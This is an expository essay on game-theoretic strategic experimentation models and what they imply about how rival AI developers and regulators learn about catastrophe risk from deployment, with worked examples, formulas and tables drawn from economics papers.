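# Strategic experimentation models of how AI rivals learn about catastrophe risk

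## What it means for rivals to learn a danger from experience

Strategic experimentation is a branch of game theory about players who do not know how good or dangerous an option is and learn by using it or watching others use it. Economists have applied it to the adoption of new equipment and to research teams. It also applies to the companies and states now building advanced AI. Suppose that two rivals keep deploying more capable systems and no catastrophe follows. Each has to decide how much to lower its estimate of the danger, and whether to speed up, carry on as before or let the other go first.

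Developers already reason this way. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Bloomberg (2025) that the risks are real and that the only way to address them is to "ship product and learn". Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote the remark to show how uncertain the risks are, and note that AI pioneers disagree about them: Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the threat, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton think it overblown. Others have already drawn a conclusion from experience so far. In August 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), his main point was that several strong models were competing, so one model now looked unlikely to dominate all the others. But the number of competitors is poor evidence about whether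 a more capable model would cause a disaster.

### The two-armed bandit

The usual starting point is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A player repeatedly chooses between a safe action, whose cost the player knows, and a risky action, whose danger the player can learn only by using it. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) gives the example of aircraft batteries. Lithium-ion batteries are lighter than the older nickel-cadmium ones, but manufacturers had to put them in service to find out how often they would fail. Airbus learned from its rival Boeing, and went back to nickel-cadmium for its A350 after a series of suspected battery fires on Boeing's 787.

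Keller and Rady model the danger as a hazard rate, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A hazard rate of 0.2 a year means an 18% chance of at least one disaster in a year of use. The players know that the rate is either high or low, but not which. The disasters are breakdowns, meaning costly failures that the players survive and learn from. A player can also put only some of its resources into the risky action. Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 comes fairly close to this. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles describe that release as a way to learn about risks before wider deployment.

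A player alone with this problem will accept some expected loss to learn whether the technology is dangerous. If it turns out to be harmless, the player can use it at low cost for years. If it breaks down, the player bears the loss and goes back to the safe action. Above some probability of danger, learning is no longer worth the expected loss, and the player stops using the technology. Economists call that probability the cutoff belief.

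### What a disaster-free record is worth

In the simplest version, a harmless technology never breaks down, and a dangerous one breaks down at hazard rate λ for each player who uses it at full strength. Let p be the prior, the probability that players assign to the technology being dangerous before they see any evidence. Let K be the total risk-taking by all players, so that K = 1 when one player uses the technology fully and K = 2 when two do.

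If the technology is dangerous, the chance of getting through a very short interval dt without a breakdown is 1 − λK·dt. Multiplying these chances together over a period of length t gives exp(−λKt). If the technology is harmless, a clean period is certain. So there are two ways to arrive at a clean record: the technology is dangerous and the players were lucky, which has probability p·exp(−λKt), or it is harmless, which has probability 1 − p. The posterior, the probability of danger after the evidence, is by Bayes' rule the lucky cases' share of all the clean ones:

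p' = p·exp(−λKt) / (1 − p + p·exp(−λKt))

If p = 50% and λ = 0.2 a year, then after five clean years with one user, exp(−λKt) is exp(−1), or about 0.37, and the posterior is 0.37/1.37, or about 27%. With two users, exp(−λKt) is exp(−2), or about 0.14, and the posterior is about 12%. The table also shows the results for a hazard one tenth as large, and the chance, as judged at the start, that the five years will not be clean.

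| Hazard rate if dangerous | Users | Probability of danger after five clean years | Chance at the outset of a breakdown within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a year | 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 0.2 a year | 2 | 12% | 43% |
| 0.02 a year | 1 | 48% | 5% |
| 0.02 a year | 2 | 45% | 9% |

The evidence depends only on the product λKt, so ten years of use by one player provide as much evidence as five years by two. This relies on Keller and Rady's assumption that the players' machines are either all good or all bad. Two AI developers who use similar methods may roughly satisfy this assumption. If their methods differ, one developer's clean record is weaker evidence about the other's systems.

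The low-hazard rows matter more for AI. A hazard rate of 0.02 a year gives an 18% chance of disaster over a decade of use, a risk few people would accept if the disaster were a catastrophe. Yet five years without a disaster barely change the estimate. Experience rules out rare dangers more slowly than frequent ones, so a player who fears a rare catastrophe can agree with a less worried rival about everything that has happened and remain almost as worried as before.

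A player also shouldn't count on being reassured. In the first row, the belief falls to 27% with probability 68% and jumps to 100% with probability 32%, which averages out to the 50% the player started with. Five years without disaster lower the players' estimate of the hazard, in the first row from 0.10 to about 0.05 a year, but they don't make the technology any safer. The lower estimate can bring a cautious player below its cutoff belief. The bandit problem contains no race, but it is reasonable to infer that a run without disaster would also remove one of the reasons for holding back in a race.

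A breakdown does not always prove that a technology is dangerous, because even a good technology may fail now and then. Suppose a good one breaks down at a rate of 0.05 a year and a bad one at 0.2. A single breakdown then raises the probability of danger from 50% to 80%. If one user instead goes five years without a breakdown, the probability falls from 50% only to 32%, because the formula now uses the difference between the two rates.

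### Good news and bad news

All this is bad-news learning, in which the events are failures and each period without one makes players more optimistic. In good-news learning, the events are successes. For example, a laboratory looking for a drug that may not exist grows more pessimistic with every month without a result.

Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, combine good news and bad news in one model, where a good technology produces breakthroughs at one rate and a bad one produces breakdowns at another. While neither has occurred, players grow more optimistic about the technology if breakdowns would come faster than breakthroughs, and more pessimistic if breakthroughs would come faster. In the bad-news case, players who act together and have started using the technology continue until a breakdown occurs. In the good-news case, they give up if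 they wait long enough without a breakthrough.

Catastrophe risk from AI is a bad-news case, so the default outcome, in which nothing happens, encourages players to take more risk.

### Free-riding and encouragement

When several players face the same bandit, each one's risk-taking also informs the others, which economists call an information externality. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) started the literature with a model of this effect. The players are alike, start from the same prior, and see everything the others do and earn, but each bears only its own losses. The risky action's payoff fluctuates around an unknown average, so players learn about it continuously rather than from a breakdown. The model does not include a race or a shared disaster.

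Learning from each other's risk-taking affects rivals in two ways. One is free-riding, in which a rival takes less risk because others' risk-taking will supply the information. The other is the encouragement effect, in which a rival takes more risk than it would alone because a good result will lead others to take risks that teach everyone more.

Hörner and Skrzypacz show how both arise with breakdowns. Suppose, for illustration, that a player on its own would use the risky technology whenever the probability of danger is below 60%, and that its rival follows this rule. At 59%, the rival is already using the technology, so the first player can stay safe, watch, and join in once the shared belief has fallen further. At 61%, the rival is idle, and if the first player is idle too, neither will ever learn more. But if the first player uses the technology for a short time without a breakdown,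 the shared belief will fall below 60% and the rival will start using it. The first player can then learn from the rival's experience without taking the risk itself. It therefore has a reason to continue at 61%, even though it would have stopped at 60% if alone.

The argument fails for good news when a single breakthrough resolves the uncertainty. A short run without a breakthrough makes everyone more pessimistic and the rival less inclined to start, and after a breakthrough there is nothing left to learn from the rival.

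To find out what happens when every player reasons like this, researchers mostly look for a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best response to the others' and depends only on the current state, here the shared belief about the danger. Players must act the same way after any two histories that lead to the same belief, so they cannot punish a rival for something it did earlier. In Bolton and Harris's equilibrium, free-riding outweighs encouragement, and the players experiment less than would be best for them as a group.

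The encouragement effect may not carry over to AI. In these models, a player wants its rival to start experimenting because the rival bears the losses from its own failures. A developer that expects to lose the market to its rival, or to be harmed by the rival's disaster, may not want this. This is an inference from how the effect works, and Bolton and Harris do not model such a case.

### Learning about the rival and about the remedy

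Rivals in an AI race also learn how capable the other side is, which affects how they compete. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between states to deploy a dangerous military technology. The states can trade safety for speed, and a disaster would affect all of them. When they discover each other's capabilities, states that are far apart compete less, and states that are close cut safety drastically to win. Overall, public information about capabilities reduces risk, except when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. The states in this model are uncertain about capability, and they do not revise their view of the hazard as they gain experience.

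Developers who praise learning from deployment often mean learning how to make the technology safer. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI describes a policy of iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, studies how people use and misuse it, and builds the next safeguards from what it finds. This kind of learning lowers λ, whereas in the formula above λ is fixed and the players learn only whether they face it.

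When no disaster follows a model's release, it is hard to tell whether the model was harmless or carefully handled, because the record is the same either way. A dispute over GPT-2 shows the difficulty. OpenAI at first withheld this language model in 2019 for fear of misuse, then released it in stages, and now describes that approach as disproportionately cautious given the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, objected that the staged release was sensible and produced lessons at each step, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He worried that the company was coming to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back.

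Some learning requires no risky use. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, Keller and Rady (2020) give players a background signal that eventually reveals the truth even if everyone plays safe. For AI, laboratory tests provide some of this information. In August 2026, OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* why it thought the risks were growing. It cited one piece of evidence of each kind: a security incident involving the company Hugging Face, and early signs that a forthcoming model might reach OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking ability.

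### Where the cases differ

Few papers model a race, an unknown hazard, learning, and rivals with different priors all together. Most include two or three of these, and their conclusions depend heavily on which ones they include. Four questions help sort the papers.

The appeal of waiting depends on who bears the harm. If each player bears only the harm from its own breakdowns, as in Keller and Rady's game, it can learn from a rival's risk-taking without being harmed, which makes waiting attractive. If the harm falls on everyone, a player who waits is still exposed to the rival's disaster and may also give up the first-mover advantage, the extra gain from deploying before a rival.

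A terminal catastrophe ends the game for every player, so nobody can act on what it reveals. The formula for a clean record stays the same, since it counts only periods in which nothing went wrong. But the reason for experimenting changes a good deal. In the bandit problem, a risky trial is worthwhile partly because a player can stop after a failure, and a terminal catastrophe removes that option.

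To make the update, a player must know K, which depends on what its rivals are doing. A player who has watched five quiet years without knowing whether the rival was running the same risk cannot tell whether the right figure is 27% or 12%. Failures may also stay hidden. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which is more information than a competitor would get from the public version.

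The formula assumes one technology with one hazard rate, but AI developers keep replacing their systems, so evidence at one level of capability may not apply to the next. Suppose there is an even chance that a new system shares the old one's hazard, and that otherwise the players return to an estimate of 50%. The 12% estimate that two users reached after five clean years then rises to 31% when the new system arrives. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases that differ little, and that OpenAI's systems may differ a lot from one to the next. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

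Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) faces the same difficulty. It argues, partly from experience with the company's earlier models, that its current models are unlikely to have harmful aims across the board without anyone knowing. But it lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. If they are right, much of the clean record so far reflects those limited capabilities, and it will be weaker evidence of safety with each more capable generation.

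## One society learning about AI harms on its own

Even a society with no rivals must decide how fast to adopt AI while knowing little about its dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that adoption should be gradual and possibly very slow. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, responds that it should often be faster, to learn about the harms. Both ask what a social planner would do, meaning an imaginary decision-maker who counts every benefit and harm to society. They disagree mostly because their planners learn in different ways.

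### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable it has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. They give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to get rid of chatbots even once it is clear that chatbots harm learning.

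If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant hazard rate λ regardless of how many sectors use the technology, so society learns equally fast even if none do. The formula for a clean record therefore applies with K fixed at 1. In the paper's numerical example, the prior probability of a disaster is 20% and λ is 0.05 a year. The probability falls to about 13% after ten years without one, 8% after twenty and 3% after forty.

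Since the information comes anyway, and a sector can switch back freely until a disaster strikes, the planner can take each year's decision on its own. Let O and N be what the old and new technologies would produce in a sector, growing at rates g_O and g_N. Let δ be the damage as a multiple of N, η the chance that a sector cannot switch back, and ρ the rate at which the planner discounts the future. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should use it when

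N − O > pλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output per year. On the right, pλη is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector unable to switch back. The bracketed term is the present value of what the sector then loses. This loss is the output it would have had from the old technology, plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

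Adoption is gradual because δ differs between sectors. Sectors with little to lose meet the condition first, and others follow as p falls and N pulls ahead of O. Adoption also tends to accelerate (a convex path). Expected damage depends on p times δ, so each time p halves, the planner can accept roughly twice the damage. Once p is small, it falls by a nearly constant percentage each year, so the acceptable damage grows by a nearly constant percentage too. If sectors differ in how much they gain from the technology rather than in how much damage they would suffer, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

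In the example, damage ranges from one to five times output, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. The new technology starts level with the old one and outgrows it by 0.6 percentage points a year. Under the condition above, the first sector should switch in about year 18, half the economy by year 35, and the last sector in year 43, when the probability of a disaster is below 3%.

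### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

If the new technology outgrows the old one by 1.8 percentage points a year, the first sector switches sooner, in about year 9. But the technology does not reach half the economy until year 48, and the last sector switches in year 59.

A sector that switches a year early gains only one year's extra output, because it could have had the later years' output by waiting. But a sector that cannot switch back after a disaster loses something in every later year, and because damage is proportional to N, the loss grows at rate g_N. The present value of this loss is the first year's loss divided by ρ − g_N. With ρ at 4%, raising g_N from 2.6% to 3.8% increases the present value from 71 to 500 times the first year's loss.

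Faster growth also increases the left side of the condition, because the gap between N and O widens more quickly. That effect is stronger at first, so the first sectors switch earlier. From about year 22 the other effect is stronger, and the faster-growing technology should be used in fewer sectors than the slower one would be. As g_N approaches ρ, optimal adoption falls to zero. The size of the effect in the example depends heavily on how close 3.8% is to 4%.

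The result also requires damage that is both large and proportional to capability. If the damage would be smaller than the sector's output, faster growth speeds up adoption. The same happens when Acemoglu and Lensman hold the damage at a fixed amount in their *Online Appendix* (2024). They defend proportional damage by pointing out that disinformation does more harm when AI writes better. The assumption is plausible for deliberate misuse, where the same abilities serve good and bad ends.

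Private firms switch earlier than the planner would want because each counts only part of the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, firms count only the square root of the damage multiple, so a firm that causes damage of five times output acts as if the damage were about 2.2 times output. The last sector then switches in about year 31 instead of 43 in one case, and year 40 instead of 59 in the other. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

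### Learning by use

Gans questions whether society can learn about these harms without using the technology. In the first period of his two-period model, a planner chooses a level of use x between 0 and 1. Full use brings a benefit b in each period and, if the technology is dangerous, a harm d larger than b. First-period use reveals any danger with probability x, so the planner learns nothing without using the technology. After a period without harm, the clean-record formula gives the posterior, with 1 − x in place of exp(−λKt).

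Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative "lab learning". In his version, evidence of harm appears with a fixed probability, whatever the level of use.

When learning requires use and the planner can withdraw the technology, early use is worth more than its first-period payoff. If the two periods count equally, full use now is worth b − pd in the first period, plus b in the second if the technology proves safe, which has probability 1 − p. The total is positive as long as p is below 2b/(d + b). Without any learning, the planner would use the technology only if p were below b/d, which is lower. (The January 2024 draft of the paper prints a minus sign in the first of these denominators, but the payoffs imply a plus.)

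### The same numbers under both assumptions

Consider an example with invented numbers. The benefit is 10 in each period, the harm is 30 if the technology is dangerous, and the probability of danger is 40%. The periods count equally, and the planner can withdraw the technology after the first. In one version, the planner always learns at the end of the first period whether the technology is dangerous. In the other, it learns this only if it uses the technology fully.

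Using the technology now is worth 4 on average in both versions. The first period yields 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2 on average. In the second period, the planner continues only if the technology is safe, which adds 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Waiting brings nothing in the first period. If information arrives with time, waiting is still better, because the planner then learns the truth and uses the technology if it is safe, which is worth 6. If information arrives only with use, using the technology now is better, because a planner who waits still expects a payoff of −2 from using it, declines again, and ends up with 0.

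If the planner cannot withdraw, using the technology now gives a payoff of −2 in each period, or −4 in total, so holding back is better in both versions. With learning by waiting, the planner holds back for one period and then decides whether to start, while with learning by use it never starts.

The table gives the planner's cutoff belief for first-period use, with the same benefit and harm.

| Can the planner withdraw? | No learning | Learning with time | Learning with use |
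|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| No | 33% | 20% | 20% for full use, 38% for partial use |

If the planner can withdraw, learning with time doesn't affect its first-period choice, because the planner gets the information either way. Waiting for information is worthwhile only when a mistake would be permanent, and the cutoff then drops to 20%. Learning with use raises the cutoff to 50% if the planner can withdraw.

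In the last cell, the planner can learn only by use and cannot withdraw. If the probability of danger is 30%, it should start at 58% of full use, whereas it would choose full use if it could learn nothing. At 36%, it should start at 44%, when without learning it would not use AI at all. Gans finds this pattern in general, with the chance to learn slowing optimists down and speeding pessimists up. On these numbers, though, only mild pessimists speed up, because above 38% the planner still does not use AI at all.

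### Which harms can be found without use

Acemoglu and Lensman call their assumption a reasonable simplification, since people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They leave experiments with early adoption in a few sectors for future work. Gans replies that laboratory evidence is least reliable where AI interacts with human behaviour. For example, generative AI may make students harder to assess and so less motivated, but over time it may also give them new ways to learn. A laboratory study would probably detect only the first effect. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, argues more bluntly that the case for a pause depends on being able to learn during it.

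Both assumptions seem right for some harms. Before releasing a model, testers can learn a good deal about whether it can break into computer systems, but very little about what a decade of chatbots does to schooling. So the two papers may be giving sound advice about different dangers, and a general call to speed up or slow down "AI" doesn't distinguish between them. There is also a middle way. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper-style essay, Gans recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues similarly propose a trial stage before a regulator decides on public release.

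The case for learning by use depends on being able to act on what one learns. Gans points out that this partly requires having an alternative to switch to. By the time a harm appears, developers may have taken one kind of AI so far that replacing it is impractical. He cites nuclear power, where military criteria shaped the choice of reactors and the industry found it hard to switch later. He favours public funding for kinds of AI that the market neglects, because they would give regulators an alternative if the dominant kind proved harmful.

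Gans treats reversible and irreversible adoption as separate cases. In practice, wider use may both reveal a harm sooner and make it harder to undo. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model, where a firm can scale a technology up but never back down. The two kinds can also interact, for example when a side effect of large-scale use takes years to appear.

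Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that the regulator cap how much the firm may scale up in each period and revise the cap as information comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose itself, given what it knows. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about the harm to society. It can still go slower than the cap so that it can stop at a low level if bad news arrives, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society does at least as well when the firm does this. Of all the rules they consider, this one gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows.

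Koh and Sanguanmoo think, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature. They argue that stronger systems have done no significant harm and that developers have learned a lot by scaling up. This is learning by use, but the lack of significant harm so far is weak evidence about dangers that are rare or appear only in more capable systems.

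### No rivals, no prize, and survivable disasters

Neither of the two original models includes rivals or a first-mover advantage. Gans's model has a single planner and no firms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each firm has a sector to itself, so a firm that waits loses some output but not its market.

A rival would limit how long a leading developer could wait and still stay ahead. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also models a single developer, but represents the rival by a deadline that lets no advance in capability come more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which thinks that if the leader halted, its closest rival would catch up in about a year. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner waits 9 or 18 years before the first sector switches to AI. Gan's figure concerns the development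 of AI, while theirs concerns its use across an economy. Even so, a leader with a one-year lead could not adopt the planner's timetable and expect to stay ahead.

Both models also assume that society survives the disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman base their 20% prior on a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10%, which they double to allow for lesser misuses. But after a disaster in their model, half of the affected sectors return to the old technology and the economy carries on. They acknowledge in a footnote that their way of trading damage against output may not hold for existential risk. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his planner always survives to the second period and can withdraw the technology then. A terminal catastrophe would remove that option, and with it his reason for using the technology early.

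Gans notes that governments set AI policy country by country, so each can learn from what happens in countries that adopt sooner. He adds that there is usually too little learning of this kind when others share its benefit.

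## Players who watch each other's breakdowns

Countries and companies that can learn from each other's failures have a reason to hold back and let someone else take the risk, but also a reason to start sooner than they would alone. *Breakdowns* provides a way to calculate how strong each reason is.

### The game

In Keller and Rady's model, N players each choose between a safe technology and a risky one. The safe technology costs s a year. The risky one costs nothing if it is harmless. If it is dangerous, it breaks down at hazard rate λ for each player who uses it fully, and each breakdown costs that player h on average. A dangerous technology therefore costs λh a year, which is more than s. The players discount the future at a rate r, start from the same prior, and see everything the others do and suffer. (When players cannot see each other's risk-taking, they come to disagree about the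 danger and do worse, as Bonatti and Hörner (2017), in *Learning to disagree in a game of experimentation*, show.)

In the simplest case, a good technology never fails, so a single breakdown anywhere proves that the technology is dangerous, and everyone permanently returns to the safe one. Keller and Rady also study the case in which a good technology fails occasionally. The main results carry over, but most of the cutoffs no longer have simple formulas.

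For example, let s = 1, h = 10, λ = 0.2, r = 0.1 and N = 2. A dangerous technology costs 2 a year on average, twice as much as the safe one. Using the safe technology forever has a present cost of s/r, or 10.

The players in this model affect each other only through information. A player gains nothing by using the technology before its rival does, and a breakdown harms only the player whose technology fails.

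### A player alone

A player who cared only about this year's costs would use the risky technology whenever its expected cost, pλh, was below s. The myopic cutoff is therefore s/(λh), which is 50% in the example.

A player who looks ahead will accept more danger, because it can stop after the first breakdown. Suppose it uses the technology until then. If the technology is harmless, it never pays anything. If the technology is dangerous, the player pays h at the first breakdown and the safe cost from then on, which together come to h + s/r, or 20. The breakdown takes five years on average to arrive, and discounting reduces the 20 by a factor of λ/(r + λ), or two thirds, to 13.3. The expected cost of trying the technology is thus 13.3p, and the cost of never trying it is 10. The two are equal at

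p = (r + λ)s / [(rh + s)λ]

which is 75%. Between 50% and 75%, the player loses money on average in the short run and makes up for it with what it learns.

A more patient player has a higher cutoff, because a breakdown here is a one-off loss, while a harmless technology saves money forever. At a discount rate of 2% instead of 10%, the player would try the technology at any probability of danger below 92%.

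Above the cutoff, a short trial is useless because it exposes the player to danger without teaching it anything that would change its plans. If the player starts at 76% and uses the technology for a month without a breakdown, its belief falls to 75.7%, and it still does not want to go on. Keller and Rady say this is why the benefit of experimenting drops suddenly to zero at the cutoff in their model, whereas in most problems of this kind it shrinks gradually as the belief nears the cutoff.

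### Two players who cooperate

Now suppose that two players want to minimise their average cost and both use the technology until one of them has a breakdown. If it is dangerous, the first breakdown comes sooner, at rate Nλ, so discounting reduces its cost by less. But only one of the players suffers it, so the cost per player is h/N + s/r, or 15 instead of 20. After discounting, this comes to 12. The expected cost is 12p, and the cutoff is

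p = (r + Nλ)s / [(rh + Ns)λ]

or 83.3%. Two cooperating players should try a technology that either of them would leave alone, because each trial informs both.

### What rivals do

Rivals count only their own costs. Suppose that all the other players are using the technology fully, and one player is deciding whether to join them for a short time. Compared with staying safe, joining costs it an extra pλh − s a year. In return, there is a chance of pλ a year that its own use will expose the danger. It then stops at once instead of at the next breakdown, and saves λh − s a year until that breakdown would have come. With N players running the risk, the next breakdown would have come fairly soon anyway, so the present value of the saving is only (λh − s)/(r + Nλ). Joining is worthwhile if

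pλh − s ≤ pλ(λh − s)/(r + Nλ)

At a belief of 70%, the extra cost of using the technology is 0.4 a year. For a player alone (N = 1), the information is worth 0.47 a year, so it uses the technology. If a rival is already using it fully, the same information is worth only 0.28, so the player would rather wait and watch. A cooperating pair would both use the technology, because both learn from the information and they would count its value twice, for a total of 0.56.

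Solving the condition for p gives the belief below which all players take full risk:

p = (r + Nλ)s / [(rh + s + (N − 1)λh)λ]

In the example this is 62.5%. Below it, in every Markov perfect equilibrium, all the players use the technology until a breakdown, as cooperating players would.

At 70%, then, each rival wants to use the technology only if the other does not. Keller and Rady show that there is only one equilibrium in which all the players follow the same strategy (a symmetric equilibrium). In that equilibrium, between 62.5% and about 79.3%, each rival uses the technology at partial strength, just enough to leave the other indifferent between using it and staying safe. Above 79.3%, neither uses it.

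The table gives total risk-taking at several beliefs, where 1 means that one player uses the technology fully.

| Probability of danger | One player alone | Each of two rivals | Two rivals together | Two cooperating players together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 78% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 2 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 65% | 1 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 2 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The encouragement effect appears in the 78% row. A player alone would have stopped at 75%, but two rivals each take a little risk, because a clean record will lead the other to take more. The effect is small, with each rival committing only 4% of its resources.

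Rivals free-ride throughout the range from 62.5% to 83.3%, taking less risk than a cooperating pair would. Between about 68% and 75%, free-riding is so strong that two rivals together take less risk than one player would alone, so adding a rival slows learning.

Each rival still does better than it would alone. At 70%, each expects a lifetime cost of 8.50, compared with 9.33 for a player alone and 8.40 for a cooperating one. The rivals therefore get about 90% of the benefit of cooperating. This is because a player who holds back avoids some of the expected cost of breakdowns.

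### More rivals, and rarer failures

The next table shows two variations on the example. The first has five players instead of two. The second keeps two players, but a dangerous technology fails a tenth as often and each failure does ten times the damage, so the average yearly damage is the same.

| Example | One player alone stops above | Cooperating players stop above | Rivals take some risk below | Rivals take full risk below |
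|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 75% | 83% | 79% | 63% |
| Five players | 75% | 92% | 81% | 55% |
| Two players, rarer and costlier failures | 55% | 58% | 57% | 54% |

With five players, cooperation would justify far more experimenting, but rivals hardly start any earlier, and they delay full use until the danger falls close to the myopic threshold of 50%. They take no risk when the danger is above about 82%, however many rivals there are.

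When failures are rare, all the cutoffs move close to 50%. Experience rules out rare dangers only slowly, so it is hardly worth taking a loss to learn about them. An AI developer that takes large risks with such a technology probably thinks the danger is unlikely or the gains are large. Learning from experience would be a weak justification for those risks, even in a model where every failure is survivable.

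### Why a clean run feeds on itself

In the symmetric equilibrium, the rivals take more risk as their fear of the technology falls, and their fear then falls faster as long as no breakdown occurs. Suppose both start out 78% sure that the technology is dangerous and nothing goes wrong. Their belief takes 5.2 years to fall to 75%, and another 4.1 years to fall to 62.5%. From then on both use the technology fully, and the next 12.5-point drop, to 50%, takes only 1.3 years.

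So rivals can speed up together without racing. Even when they have nothing to win by being first, each year without a breakdown makes them all less cautious. An observer who saw two AI developers deploying more and more boldly might wrongly conclude that each was afraid of falling behind.

When the players accelerate to full use, they still think the technology is more likely dangerous than harmless, by 62.5% to 37.5%. Rivals who initially put the chance of danger at 78% have a 59% chance of reaching that point without a breakdown. If the technology is dangerous, they will find out later, when more of it is in use. This plan is reasonable in the model because the players lose 10 from the first breakdown and then stop, which they could not do after a terminal catastrophe.

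### Going first can be the better role

Besides the symmetric equilibrium, Keller and Rady construct equilibria in which each player, at any given belief, uses the technology either fully or not at all. In the example, one player can then start using it at a belief of about 82% while the other watches. That is higher than the 79.3% of the symmetric equilibrium and close to the cooperative cutoff.

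In the most unequal of these equilibria, one player, A, uses the technology alone until the belief has fallen to about 78%, which takes about a year and a half if it starts at 82%. The other player, B, then uses it alone for nearly four years while A watches. When the belief reaches 62.5%, both use it.

At a belief of 80%, A does better than B, even though A runs the risk when a breakdown is most likely. A expects a lifetime cost of 9.5, while B expects 10, exactly what it would expect if the risky technology did not exist. B starts only if A's trial has gone well, and the expected cost of B's own long trial then cancels everything it gained by waiting. A's trial is short, and A then watches during B's longer one.

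The players can share the burden more evenly by swapping roles more often. The model doesn't determine who goes first, and if both rivals expected to be B, neither would start. For AI, the example at least shows that waiting for a rival to take the risk is less attractive if the rival will later stop and wait for you.

### Refusing free information

In the symmetric equilibrium, players would turn down some free information, even though they are willing to accept breakdowns to get information.

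Suppose both rivals hold a belief of 70%, and someone offers a free test whose result both will see. The test is equally likely to move the belief to 65% or 75%. Without it, each player expects a lifetime loss of 8.50. With it, each expects 7.81 after a good result and 9.27 after a bad one, an average of 8.54, so the test makes both slightly worse off.

The reason is that the rival cuts back after a bad result, just when its experience would be most useful to the other player. The rival raises its risk-taking from 0.38 to 0.73 after a good result and cuts it to 0.15 after a bad one. But its risk-taking is worth more to the other player when danger is more likely. In the example, one year of a rival's full use is worth 0.3 when the believed chance of danger is 65%, and 0.5 when it is 75%.

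The loss is tiny, about half a percent. Keller and Rady show that players would refuse any test whose possible results all leave the belief between 62.5% and 79.3%. A somewhat stronger test can also do harm. For example, a test that moved the belief from 70% to either 60% or 80%, with equal chances, would raise the expected cost from 8.50 to 8.60. A test that settled the question would reduce it to 7, and everyone would want it. Players also benefit from watching a rival use the technology, because a breakdown would move the belief to 100%. This is a poor argument against AI safety testing, but it suggests that a weak test could disappoint its sponsors if the main effect of a worrying result is to make everyone wait for someone else.

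### How this differs from waiting for good news

Ten years before *Breakdowns*, Keller and Rady solved the opposite case with Cripps in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (2005). They studied a risky option that produces successes at random times if it is good and none if it is bad. In their example, health authorities in different places try out a new drug. One success proves that the drug works, and all the authorities adopt it.

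Suppose the old drug is worth 1 a year and the new one, if it works, produces successes worth 10 each at a rate of 0.2 a year. An authority on its own gives up on the new drug when the probability that it is worthless reaches 75%. Two that cooperate continue until that probability reaches 83.3%. Both cutoffs are the same as in the earlier example.

Adding rivals affects the two games differently. In the symmetric equilibrium of the drug game, rivals stop at 75%, the same point as an authority alone, and Keller and colleagues show that this holds for any number of rivals. There is no encouragement effect, because one success settles the question. In the breakdown game, rivals start from as high as 79.3%.

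The pace also changes in opposite directions. Without a success, the authorities lose hope and cut back their trials, so the belief approaches 75% but never reaches it. Players in the other game gain confidence as long as no breakdown occurs, and they speed up until all of them are going at full speed.

The two groups also make different mistakes. Authorities may abandon a drug that works because success came slowly. Players who fear breakdowns may be too frightened to start using a harmless technology, but once they start, they never abandon it. Applying the drug-trial results to AI catastrophe risk would therefore be a serious error, because those results suggest that rivals experiment less when nothing happens, while rivals waiting for a disaster experiment more.

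### Is free-riding a product of the method?

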